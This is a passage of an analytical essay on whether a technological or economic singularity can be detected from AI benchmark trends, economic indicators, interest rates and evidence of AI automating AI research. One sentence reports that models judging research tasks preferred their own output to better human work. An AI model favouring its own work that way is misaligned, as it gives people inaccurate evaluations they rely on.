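A shrinking doubling time is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on both the generation time (how long a round takes) and how much each round adds. It can fall towards zero while every round still takes six months. Only the generation time can satisfy the Zeno condition, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

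He sketches a possible alternative in which progress starts as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs. When generation times get close to their minimum, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off. Researchers could measure real acceleration during the climb, but it would not be leading to infinity.

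A plain tenfold speed-up would be little comfort to anyone worried about the consequences. Ord points out that it would deliver a decade of progress every year.

### Ten, twenty, thirty percent

Suppose that a trusted measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after that. The growth rate itself is rising, and a reader of the economic models might take this as the signature of a hyperbola. Ord works out what happens if the pattern simply continues. The growth rate in month t is then 0.1t, and capability follows

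A = e^(0.05t²)

starting from 1. After a year it has risen about 1,300-fold, and after two years about three trillion-fold. It is still finite on every later date.

The three monthly figures would fit many other curves equally well. The growth rate might level off at 35 percent because training runs could not get any shorter. A curve could also pass through 10, 20 and 30 percent and reach infinity in month 12, or in month 120. Whether an explosion occurs depends on an integral over every level of capability up to infinity, and slow growth at one level can be offset by faster growth at another. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a finite range can neither confirm that an explosion is under way nor rule one out.

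Predictions that progress will level off face the same difficulty. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis argued that natural growth processes that look exponential always turn out to be S-curves. He suggested that Kurzweil's "knee" could be the moment when the S-curve starts to fall away from the exponential, which would leave room for only about ten times the growth already achieved. A standard S-curve's percentage shortfall from the original exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is therefore 10 percent at a tenth of the ceiling but only 1 percent at a hundredth, which most measurements of AI would miss. Much of the growth has happened by the time the bend is visible, and until then Modis's ceiling depends on an assumption about the curve, just as Kurzweil's exponential does.

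In the satirical post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fits a hyperbola to each of five measures of AI progress, keeps the only one whose data curves towards infinity, and uses it to predict the date of the singularity to the millisecond, with a countdown. The precision comes from choosing a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a specific time.

### A statistical test for a runaway

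Some researchers think local measurements are stronger evidence than this. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a test that AI companies and regulators could run on ordinary records of benchmark scores, computing power and energy use. The proposal is an attempt to provide what critics of the singularity have long asked for, and it makes the necessary assumptions unusually easy to see.

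The test estimates an elasticity, p, the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 percent. In the standard equation, p is the exponent r. An analyst plots the logarithm of speed against the logarithm of capability for a window of recent data, takes the slope as the estimate of p, then moves the window forward and repeats the calculation. If p is above 1 by more than the statistical error, and no shortage of power or bandwidth is limiting progress, Jafari and colleagues count this as evidence for a runaway.

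They back this up with a theorem. If the speed of improvement is at least aIᵖ, where I is capability, a is a positive constant and p is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity within a time of

I^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

The theorem is correct, but its condition has to hold at every level of capability above some threshold. Data from any period cover only the levels that AI has already passed.

In Ord's monthly example, the elasticity p in month t is 1 + 10/t², or 2.1 in month 3, 1.07 in month 12 and 1.02 in month 24. It falls towards 1 but always stays above it. With accurate enough data, the rolling test would therefore signal a runaway in every window, even though the curve never reaches infinity. The theorem doesn't apply because it requires p to stay above 1 by some fixed margin.

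A negative result can also be inconclusive, because a test can miss an elasticity above 1 when there is too little data. Jafari and colleagues say that if the test keeps failing to show such an elasticity, and physical limits cap the speed of improvement in a suitable way, this "certifies nonsingularity". By their formula, however, detecting an elasticity of 1.1 with the usual error rates would take about 620 independent observations if the logarithms of speed and capability varied equally. The leading AI companies don't release enough record-breaking models for that.

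The physical limits are the more promising part, but they also depend on an assumption. A cap on electricity or bandwidth limits how much work the computers can do. This rules out a finite-time singularity only if the capability gained per unit of work doesn't grow too fast as AI improves. If a system twice as capable got four times as much improvement from the same electricity, a fixed power supply alone would not prevent a singularity in these equations.

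Ord also assumes that it is useful to sort curves by what they do at infinity, although he expects every real process to hit a limit first. He says only that he hopes the distinctions will still be useful. A defender of the rolling test could answer that we only need to know whether capability might rise a thousandfold within a few years, and that the present elasticity has some bearing on that. This use of the test seems right to me, but it gives up the claim that the test can certify a singularity.

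### What the scale does to the curve

Any such test also has to measure capability, and no agreed unit exists. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on which of two AI systems was more intelligent, they could still disagree about how much more, and the shape of the curve depends on the answer.

Chess is the clearest case. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and by the Elo formula a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent improve exponentially, growing by about a third every year.

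A finite-time singularity remains after this change of scale, because if a quantity goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm. But acceleration may disappear. The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

Elasticity is even more fragile. Jafari and colleagues state that their estimates don't depend on how analysts weight the benchmarks or rescale the individual scores, but moving the zero changes the result. If capability grows exponentially, the elasticity p is exactly 1. Adding 50 points to every score raises the measured elasticity at an original score of 100 to 1.5, which counts as a runaway under the test. Jafari and colleagues set their zero at a chosen reference date, so the choice of date affects the result.

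Their scale has a further oddity. It measures how far an AI's errors have fallen towards the lowest level possible, so a system that reached that level on every task would have a finite score. If the floor is real, capability on this scale can't go to infinity. (Their definition of a singularity also includes an infinitely steep rise to a finite level, which would remain possible.)

Some scales reach infinity when nothing extraordinary has happened. If a machine makes ten mistakes in every 100 hours of work, and its makers reduce that number by two each year, it will make no mistakes after five years, and its average time between mistakes will be infinite.

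| Year | Mistakes per 100 hours | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 0 | infinite |

The right-hand column is a perfect hyperbola with a finite-time singularity in year 5. The middle column shows steady progress towards a machine that does one job without mistakes. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from how people measure something.

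He applies the idea to one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes successfully half the time. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, a June 2026 newsletter that cites The Economist, puts it at more than a working day for the latest models, up from less than an hour at the start of 2025. That is about three doublings in a year and a half.

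An infinite time horizon would mean that an AI could do tasks like those in METR's collection, mostly routine professional work on a computer, with complete reliability at any length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at having original ideas. Ord also observes that the time horizon measures duration, not speed, so its growth gives no particular reason to expect generation times to shrink. The tasks stop at 16 hours of human work, and METR says that the current version of the collection can't be used to estimate longer horizons.

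### The Epoch Capabilities Index in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale to avoid depending on any one test. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. The index is probably the best public record for detecting acceleration in general capability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in April, using the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which they described as a "singularity" model. They then fitted each curve to the earlier data only and checked how well it predicted the following six months, which is a much better test than seeing which curve best fits data already collected.

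Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But on each measure several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate. They also warned that the acceleration was in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because computers can check answers automatically. Progress in other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much.

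By September, Epoch AI put the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the older kind of model. A change from one straight line to a steeper one is acceleration, but neither line has a finite-time singularity, and the change looks more like the effect of a new method than of a feedback loop.

A hyperbola could fit nearly as well. For example, a hyperbola that reaches infinity in September 2034 can match Epoch AI's line at both ends of the fitted period, September 2024 and June 2026. Between those dates the two never differ by more than 1.2 points. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a single model is larger than that, with GPT-5.5 Pro, for instance, given a range from 159 to 165.

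The line and the hyperbola stay close together even when extended. For 12 November 2026, the line gives 168.0 and the hyperbola 169.7. Both figures are well inside Epoch AI's 90 percent range for a new record on that date (164.5 to 174.1), so a single score could hardly distinguish between them.

A short gap between records also does not necessarily mean that progress has slowed. At the end of August, the best score in Epoch AI's data was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had achieved in June. That score was about 2.5 points below the line but still inside the 90 percent range for that date.

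Even a confirmed hyperbola on such an index would need careful interpretation. For its mathematics score, Epoch AI uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the odds of a correct answer grow exponentially with ability. Steady gains in ability therefore mean exponential growth in the odds, as with Elo ratings. In the basic form of this model, an AI that answered every question correctly would have an infinite score even if its ability were limited, because the test would have no questions hard enough to show that limit.

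Adding harder questions solves that problem but can change the results. In September 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis changed the mix of tests in its index twice within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 first led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61, then by 57 to 55, and then tied with it at 53. Anyone who compared scores across the versions would have thought both models had become worse.

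### What a short stretch of data can show

Recent data can still refute a specific forecast. A hyperbola with fixed constants gives a value for next year, and if the real figure falls well short, that hyperbola is wrong, as von Foerster's was. The data can also show that the pace has changed. A 2024 forecast that the index would keep rising by 6 points a year would have been clearly wrong by 2026.

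Ord accepts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He suggests watching how the elasticity changes. In the monthly example, its fall from 2.1 to 1.07 within a year would have been a useful warning against expecting a finite-time singularity, even though every reading was above 1. An elasticity that held steady at 2 over a thousandfold rise in capability would be much more worrying, provided the scale had not been chosen to produce that result.

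The most useful figures may be the leading AI companies' generation times, which outsiders can't yet see. Ord proposes requiring the companies to report them, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it. Release dates are a poor substitute. In Epoch AI's data, a new record came every 65 days on average between September 2024 and October 2025, and every 41 days from then until June 2026. But several companies took turns setting the records, and each may have needed far longer to get from one generation of its own models to the next.

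If a company's generation time fell from twelve months to six and then to three, the pattern so far would match Solomonoff's example. If it then stayed at three months while AI did nearly all the research, capability could still grow enormously, but there could be no finite-time singularity until the generation time started shrinking again.

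## Looking for a singularity in economic data

AI companies don't publish their generation times, but governments publish figures on output, wages, profits and investment. The Yale economist William Nordhaus was one of the first to search those figures for signs of a singularity. He circulated a draft in 2015, revised it as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017), and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* (Nordhaus 2021). He defines the singularity as a steep and continuing rise in economic growth, with a threshold of 20 percent a year.

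Between 1940 and 2014, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 percent a year, yet the American economy never grew at anything like that pace. Nordhaus's explanation was that people need physical goods such as food, and that producing almost anything takes labour, energy and materials as well as information. Runaway growth is possible only if information can readily replace those other inputs.

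### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 percent.

Suppose a firm spends $100 on computing and $100 on labour, and computing then becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If the elasticity is 2, the firm will use four times as much computing per worker. At half the relative price, this doubles its spending on computing relative to labour, so computing rises from half to two thirds of the firm's costs. If the elasticity is 0.5, the firm will use only about 1.4 times as much computing per worker, and computing falls to 41 percent of costs. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the firm will use twice as much computing per worker, and computing remains half of costs.

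| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of costs after one halving of its price | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 54% | 85% |
| 2 | 67% | 99.9% |

Below 1, then, computers matter less to the economy the cheaper they get, because spending shifts to whatever has stayed expensive. Above 1, they gradually take over. This affects growth because each input counts in proportion to its weight in production. With α for the weight of capital, which in a competitive economy equals its share of income, Nordhaus's model has

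growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

If the elasticity is above 1 and capital keeps improving, α climbs towards 1 and slow-growing labour no longer limits output. People can also invest part of the output in more capital, but not in more labour. Late in the process, output is proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its quality. Capital then grows at a rate proportional to its quality, so if quality improves by 10 percent a year, the growth rate also rises by 10 percent a year.

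Nordhaus ran a simulation to check that this was not a mistake or thousands of years away. With a constant labour force, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200 percent a year, although workers' share of income shrank towards zero.

This is a double exponential, like Kurzweil's, and not a finite-time singularity. Nordhaus did not draw that distinction, as *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) points out.

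Nordhaus's equations also leave out the intelligence explosion. Capital improves by 10 percent a year however much of it there is, so machines never speed up the design of better machines. Growth could explode in this model if robots that never got more intelligent became cheap enough to do everyone's work. Good's mechanism could also be about to start while every measure in the model looked normal.

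### What Nordhaus found

Nordhaus looked first at what people buy. If they spent a growing share of their income on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, the economy would shift towards its most dynamic industries and grow faster. In American data for 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, spending tended to shift slightly the other way, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards information goods could only have raised growth to the information industry's own rate, so Nordhaus thought a true runaway had to come from production.

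For production, his 2017 revision contains six tests, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists the same six from the published article. Readers discussing that article in *Are we approaching the singularity?* on the Effective Altruism Forum also described tests of capital prices and wage growth, and one counted seven tests, five of which had failed. The table gives the results from the 2017 version.

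| What Nordhaus measured | What should happen as a singularity approaches | What US data showed | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Close to 1, on either side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Peaked in the 1950s, and ran at 1 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Weakly positive |
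| Capital stock relative to output | Rises faster and faster | Fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100 percent | Rose slowly | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth outside information technology | Rises, if official figures miss the gains from computers | No broad rise up to 2014 | Negative |

The last test answered Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that productivity was exploding in Silicon Valley and that statisticians had no good way to measure it. Nordhaus agreed that official figures understate some gains, such as those from mobile phones. But if computers were improving much faster than the figures show, the industries that use them would appear to get more and more output from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no such pattern across the economy.

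The elasticity is the most important number in the model and the one least constrained by the data. The economy would eventually stagnate at an elasticity of 0.95 and explode at 1.05, but the estimates could not distinguish between these values. Nordhaus added that there is no reason why the elasticity should stay constant.

For the two positive tests, he calculated how long the trends would take to reach singularity levels. In his simulation, growth passed 20 percent a year when capital's share of income passed 80 percent. At its recent pace, the actual share would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take twenty years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach its singularity level. He concluded that "the Singularity is not near".

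These dates are weaker than the rest of his results, because calculating them by extending the old trend assumes that growth won't break away from it, which is the claim under test. Nordhaus's own model also doesn't require capital's share to rise in a straight line. With an elasticity of 1.25, the share goes from 40 to 80 percent once the effective amount of capital per worker has grown about 7,800-fold, which would take 79 years at 12 percent a year but only 22 years at 50 percent. One participant in the forum discussion objected that the method used a fairly small amount of short-term data and made much stronger assumptions about technological change than Roodman's model. Nordhaus did show that no runaway of this kind was visible in American data up to about 2014, although anyone who thought the singularity was already under way should have expected some sign of it.

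### Twelve indicators in 2026

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab revived the exercise with a public tracker that it updates every month. *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's six measures: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped the elasticity and the unrecorded productivity gains because nobody produces regular, reliable estimates of them. It dropped the ratio of capital to output for a different reason, which affects how we should read Nordhaus's results.

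The new measures include energy use, real interest rates and the network-adjusted capital share. When a customer buys a laptop, part of the price goes to workers and part to the owners of machines and buildings, at the factory, at its suppliers and at their suppliers in turn. The network-adjusted capital share is the fraction that goes to these owners along the whole chain. At 100 percent, machines would be making more machines with no paid human work at any stage. This measure is the closest of the twelve indicators to a direct measurement of the loop that would drive explosive growth.

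The lab grades each indicator against a range of values that it simulates from older data:

1. It fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for the way in which a good or bad year tends to carry over into the next. (For shares, which cannot exceed 100 percent, it first converts the figures to a scale without an upper limit.)
2. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each one, so that the range reflects uncertainty about the trend itself.
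3. It simulates the years after 2019 from each of these refitted models, centring the results on where the trend line stood in 2010.
4. It compares the average of the past year's real data with the simulated range. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th as mild, and one at or below the 20th as contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

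On 1 July 2026 the ratings were as follows.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output; total factor productivity; labour productivity; network-adjusted capital share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy consumption |
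| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation" in these results. The May reading in its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) had two strong, three mild and seven neutral ratings. Since then, only the rating for real interest rates had changed, from neutral to mild.

The six positive ratings, with no contradictory ones, are weaker evidence of a pattern than they may seem. If the indicators were independent and still varied around their 2010 levels, two or three of the twelve would get a mild or strong rating by chance, and six or more would do so only about 2 percent of the time. But several of the indicators overlap, and using 2010 as the baseline makes a positive rating more likely for any series that was already rising.

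### A ratio that could go either way

Nordhaus expected the capital stock to rise faster and faster relative to output as a singularity approached. The ratio of capital to output was falling in the data, and he counted this as evidence against the singularity. The Stanford lab argues that the ratio might rise at first, as some kinds of capital multiply before automation has done much for output. But once capital accumulation drives growth, each unit of capital would probably produce more and more output, so the ratio would fall.

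Nordhaus's equations allow the ratio of capital to output to rise or fall. When production relies entirely on capital, output is proportional to the number of machines multiplied by their quality, so the number of machines falls relative to output as the machines improve. If statisticians adjust fully for quality, the ratio rises and then levels off. The direction therefore depends on how far the economy has progressed and how well the statistics capture quality, both of which are auxiliary assumptions. This means that one of Nordhaus's negative results is not evidence for or against a singularity. He did at least commit to a direction before checking the data, which let other economists find the problem.

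### Trends older than modern AI

Both indicators with a strong rating are continuing long upward trends, which the lab itself describes as historical and "without signs of abatement". Nordhaus had already found capital's share of income rising in 2017, and noted that some analysts attributed much of the increase to housing or measurement errors.

Its method deliberately gives such trends a high rating. The simulated range stays at the 2010 level, so a series that has risen at the same pace since 1997 is now sixteen years of growth above its baseline. The lab says it wanted a trend's persistence to count as evidence. That is defensible, since an approaching singularity would keep capital's share rising. But so would whatever drove the share up in 2005, if it were still at work. A strong rating therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations. A much steeper rise than before 2019 would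 be better evidence, and a range centred on the extended trend would detect it. The network-adjusted share in electronics, where one might expect a self-sustaining loop of machines to appear early, is flat or slightly falling.

### What interest rates imply

Output figures describe the recent past, whereas interest rates depend partly on what people expect. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used interest rates to test whether investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them a high return. Real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should therefore be high if investors expect a singularity, whether they think it will end well or badly. Long-term rates were low at the time, and the three economists concluded that investors did not expect either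 outcome within about thirty years.

In the standard textbook version,

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth of consumption

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose that impatience is 1 percent a year and γ is 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone whose consumption has doubled. Investors who expect 2 percent growth and no risk of extinction will then accept a real rate of 3 percent. If they are certain of five years of ordinary growth followed by five years at 30 percent, the ten-year rate should be about 17 percent. No rich country has rates like that.

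A less confident belief is much harder to detect in interest rates. If investors give the same explosion a 50 percent chance, the ten-year rate is 7.7 percent, and if they give it a 10 percent chance, the rate is only 3.8 percent. This is because money is worth most in the futures where nothing dramatic happens, so those futures dominate the price of a bond. A 10 percent chance of extinction within the decade would also add only about one percentage point to the rate. Ordinary interest rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a singularity within ten years, but investors could still think one is quite possible.

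They are also evidence about investors, who may be wrong. A believer who thinks so can borrow at today's low rates and spend the money, or bet on rates going up. (This is more attractive to someone who expects abundance than to someone who expects extinction, unless the rest of the market comes round in time for the bet to pay.)

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for a more direct connection in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If each release had made a singularity seem more likely, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and they stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model of asset prices, this means that investors had lowered their expectations of growth, or had come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely. The models may have been impressive but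 fallen short of what investors had hoped for. There were also few major releases in those two years, and bond prices respond to a lot of other news.

The Stanford lab's interest-rate indicator rose in 2026, as Chow and his colleagues would expect if a singularity were becoming more likely. But heavy borrowing could also explain the rise, since it pushes rates up whether or not anyone expects 30 percent growth. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on data centres and other capital than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), so they need outside funding.

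### What investment implies

The spending itself is the most dramatic economic sign of AI so far. Understanding AI put the capital spending of those four companies and Microsoft at 1.33 percent of American GDP in 2025 and 2.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter they spent $230 billion, 118 percent more than a year earlier. If their spending kept growing at that pace, it would exceed today's entire GDP in about five years, so either that growth must slow soon or the economy must grow much faster.

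Companies can have good reasons to invest on this scale without expecting a singularity. Suppose the five keep spending 2.3 percent of GDP a year, what they buy lasts five years, and they want a 10 percent return. They would need to earn about 3 percent of GDP a year from it, after running costs. That would be an enormous industry, but an economy could add it once and then return to 2 percent growth.

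Share prices show a similar pattern for one occupation. Mukherjee's *The AI productivity boom has begun* describes research by Alex Blumenfeld, Jonathon Hazell and two other economists on companies that depend on software engineers but do not sell software or supply the chip industry. They measured how the companies' shares moved with an index of AI stocks, and how this varied with each company's spending on programmers' pay. They found that between November 2022 and December 2025, AI raised the market's valuation of software engineers' productivity by the equivalent of a permanent 32.6 percent increase. This is a large gain in the level of productivity rather than its growth rate. If software engineering accounted for 2 percent of the economy, the gain would raise output once, by well under 1 percent.

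In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of the economy as a whole. They found that data-centre investment had climbed sharply, while AI's effects on employment and productivity were still small. Productivity growth had recently picked up, but they thought the causes probably predated the spread of generative AI.

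### Could output stay normal until late?

Believers in a singularity reply that its effects would show up in output last. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains came in waves, long after the first investments in computers. Carollo and colleagues report that most American firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so even a very capable system would have had little chance to affect total output.

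A simple calculation shows how long the delay could be. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, and machines take over 2 percent of the original tasks each year at negligible cost, while displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. After 25 years, machines do half the tasks and output per worker has doubled. After 45 years, they do 90 percent and it has risen tenfold.

| Year | Tasks done by machines | Growth of output per worker in that year |
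|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 4% |
| 30 | 60% | 5% |
| 45 | 90% | 20% |
| 49 | 98% | 100% |

Automation proceeds at a constant pace, but growth reaches Nordhaus's threshold only five years before machines can do everything. Capital's share of income would give no warning either, because as long as any task still needs people, that task is the bottleneck and nearly all the income goes to the people who do it. Nordhaus's main signals would therefore come very late in this economy, although he expected the decline of labour to "flash warning signals" long in advance. The example is extreme, because real firms can rearrange their work to need less of whatever is scarce, which would make the effects appear earlier.

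More detailed data may show an effect sooner. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab studied payroll records from 25,000 American firms. It found that since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Across all ages, employment had grown by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2 percent in the least exposed. A decline in jobs for young programmers fits Vinge's forecast about automation, but the cause is still disputed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms encouraged their staff to use AI.

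Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, has warned against relying on "lagging indicators", although the lab's tracker uses direct measures of economic impact rather than more speculative leading indicators. This makes the tracker slow to detect a change, but its results are hard to dispute. If growth reaches 20 percent a year, most people will notice without a statistical test.

The delay is least problematic for the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion. AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so machines could take it over completely while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Neutral ratings for output and productivity are therefore only weak evidence against Good's mechanism. They are stronger evidence against the view that a gradual economic take-off began several years ago.

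But believers who dismiss flat productivity because economic data lag should not treat capital's rising share of income as confirmation, since that figure comes from the same national accounts and was rising before the technology existed. They should also say how long the delay can last. If AI systems could do almost all office work by 2028, for example, and American output was still growing by 2 percent a year in 2038, slow adoption would no longer be a good explanation.

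## Testing whether AI research can feed on itself

Good's mechanism rests on four premises about AI research that people can test before any effect shows up in wages or output. AI has to be able to do AI research, and better AI has to do it better. The gains have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. There also has to be enough computing power for the experiments that the extra research would require. If any premise fails, the loop slows down, although AI could still become very capable with people doing part of the work.

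### From writing code to doing research

In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

METR repeated the experiment with later models. AI cut the time tasks took by about 18 percent for programmers from the first trial and about 4 percent for new recruits, though both results were compatible with no effect. The true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Such a trial needs people willing to do half of their tasks without AI, and those people are getting harder to find.

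Evidence from inside an AI company looks much more dramatic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Such a poll is weak evidence, because METR's programmers had been wrong even about whether AI was speeding them up.

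Sceptics object that programming matters less to research than deciding which problems are worth working on and which results to trust. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability. It picked 129 moments in research sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had begun a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. This judge preferred the model's idea in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for Claude Mythos Preview, the best model of April 2026.

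The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favours the model. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the researcher chooses badly in one decision in ten, Mythos Preview would have improved on the researcher's choice in roughly a quarter of all decisions.

Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. That is roughly ten times the hours two people work in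 a week, so the result doesn't show that the agents achieved more per hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

An outside test produced less favourable results. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and had its staff grade the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A judge with that bias would inflate Anthropic's figures, although the 20 percent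 result shows that Anthropic's judge didn't always favour the model's work.

Epoch AI mostly analyses the AI industry rather than training models, so its test is only indirect evidence of whether AI research can feed on itself. Together, the results suggest that AI can do much of the work of AI research and some of the planning, but is still unreliable at deciding what to investigate.

This remainder matters less the faster it shrinks. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company argues that most progress in AI is incremental, and that people may soon be needed only to set directions, which it puts at a single-digit percentage of the work.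 If that share were 5 percent and never shrank, the work could get at most twenty times faster.

A runaway therefore requires the human share to keep falling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that the share doesn't have to reach zero if it falls fast enough. Tadepalli, an economist at the research centre GovAI, estimated the pace from METR's time horizon. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people, so three doublings would leave people about 6 percent of that work. The estimate assumes that a model that can do one task of a given length can do every research task of that length. Epoch AI's results make this doubtful, because the models' weak points were originality and judgement, and a short task can need both.

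### Whether better AI is better at improving AI

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in machine intelligence would follow. One of his six objections was that advocates confuse being able to do a task with being able to improve at it. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but this had not helped anyone design better neural networks. People had made every improvement to the learning algorithms by hand. Walsh added that people have the same limitation, since they find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn.

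The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had listed almost the same six objections a year before Walsh, and he tried to answer them in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). He thought this one was probably the strongest. He answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research, so it would improve its successor if improvement were possible. But the definition doesn't establish whether the machines that come before a superintelligence are good enough at AI research to produce one.

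Some evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same program for training a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these speed-ups depends on how slow the original program was, so the result does not mean that real training runs are 52 times faster. The comparison between models is still fair because they all started from the same program.

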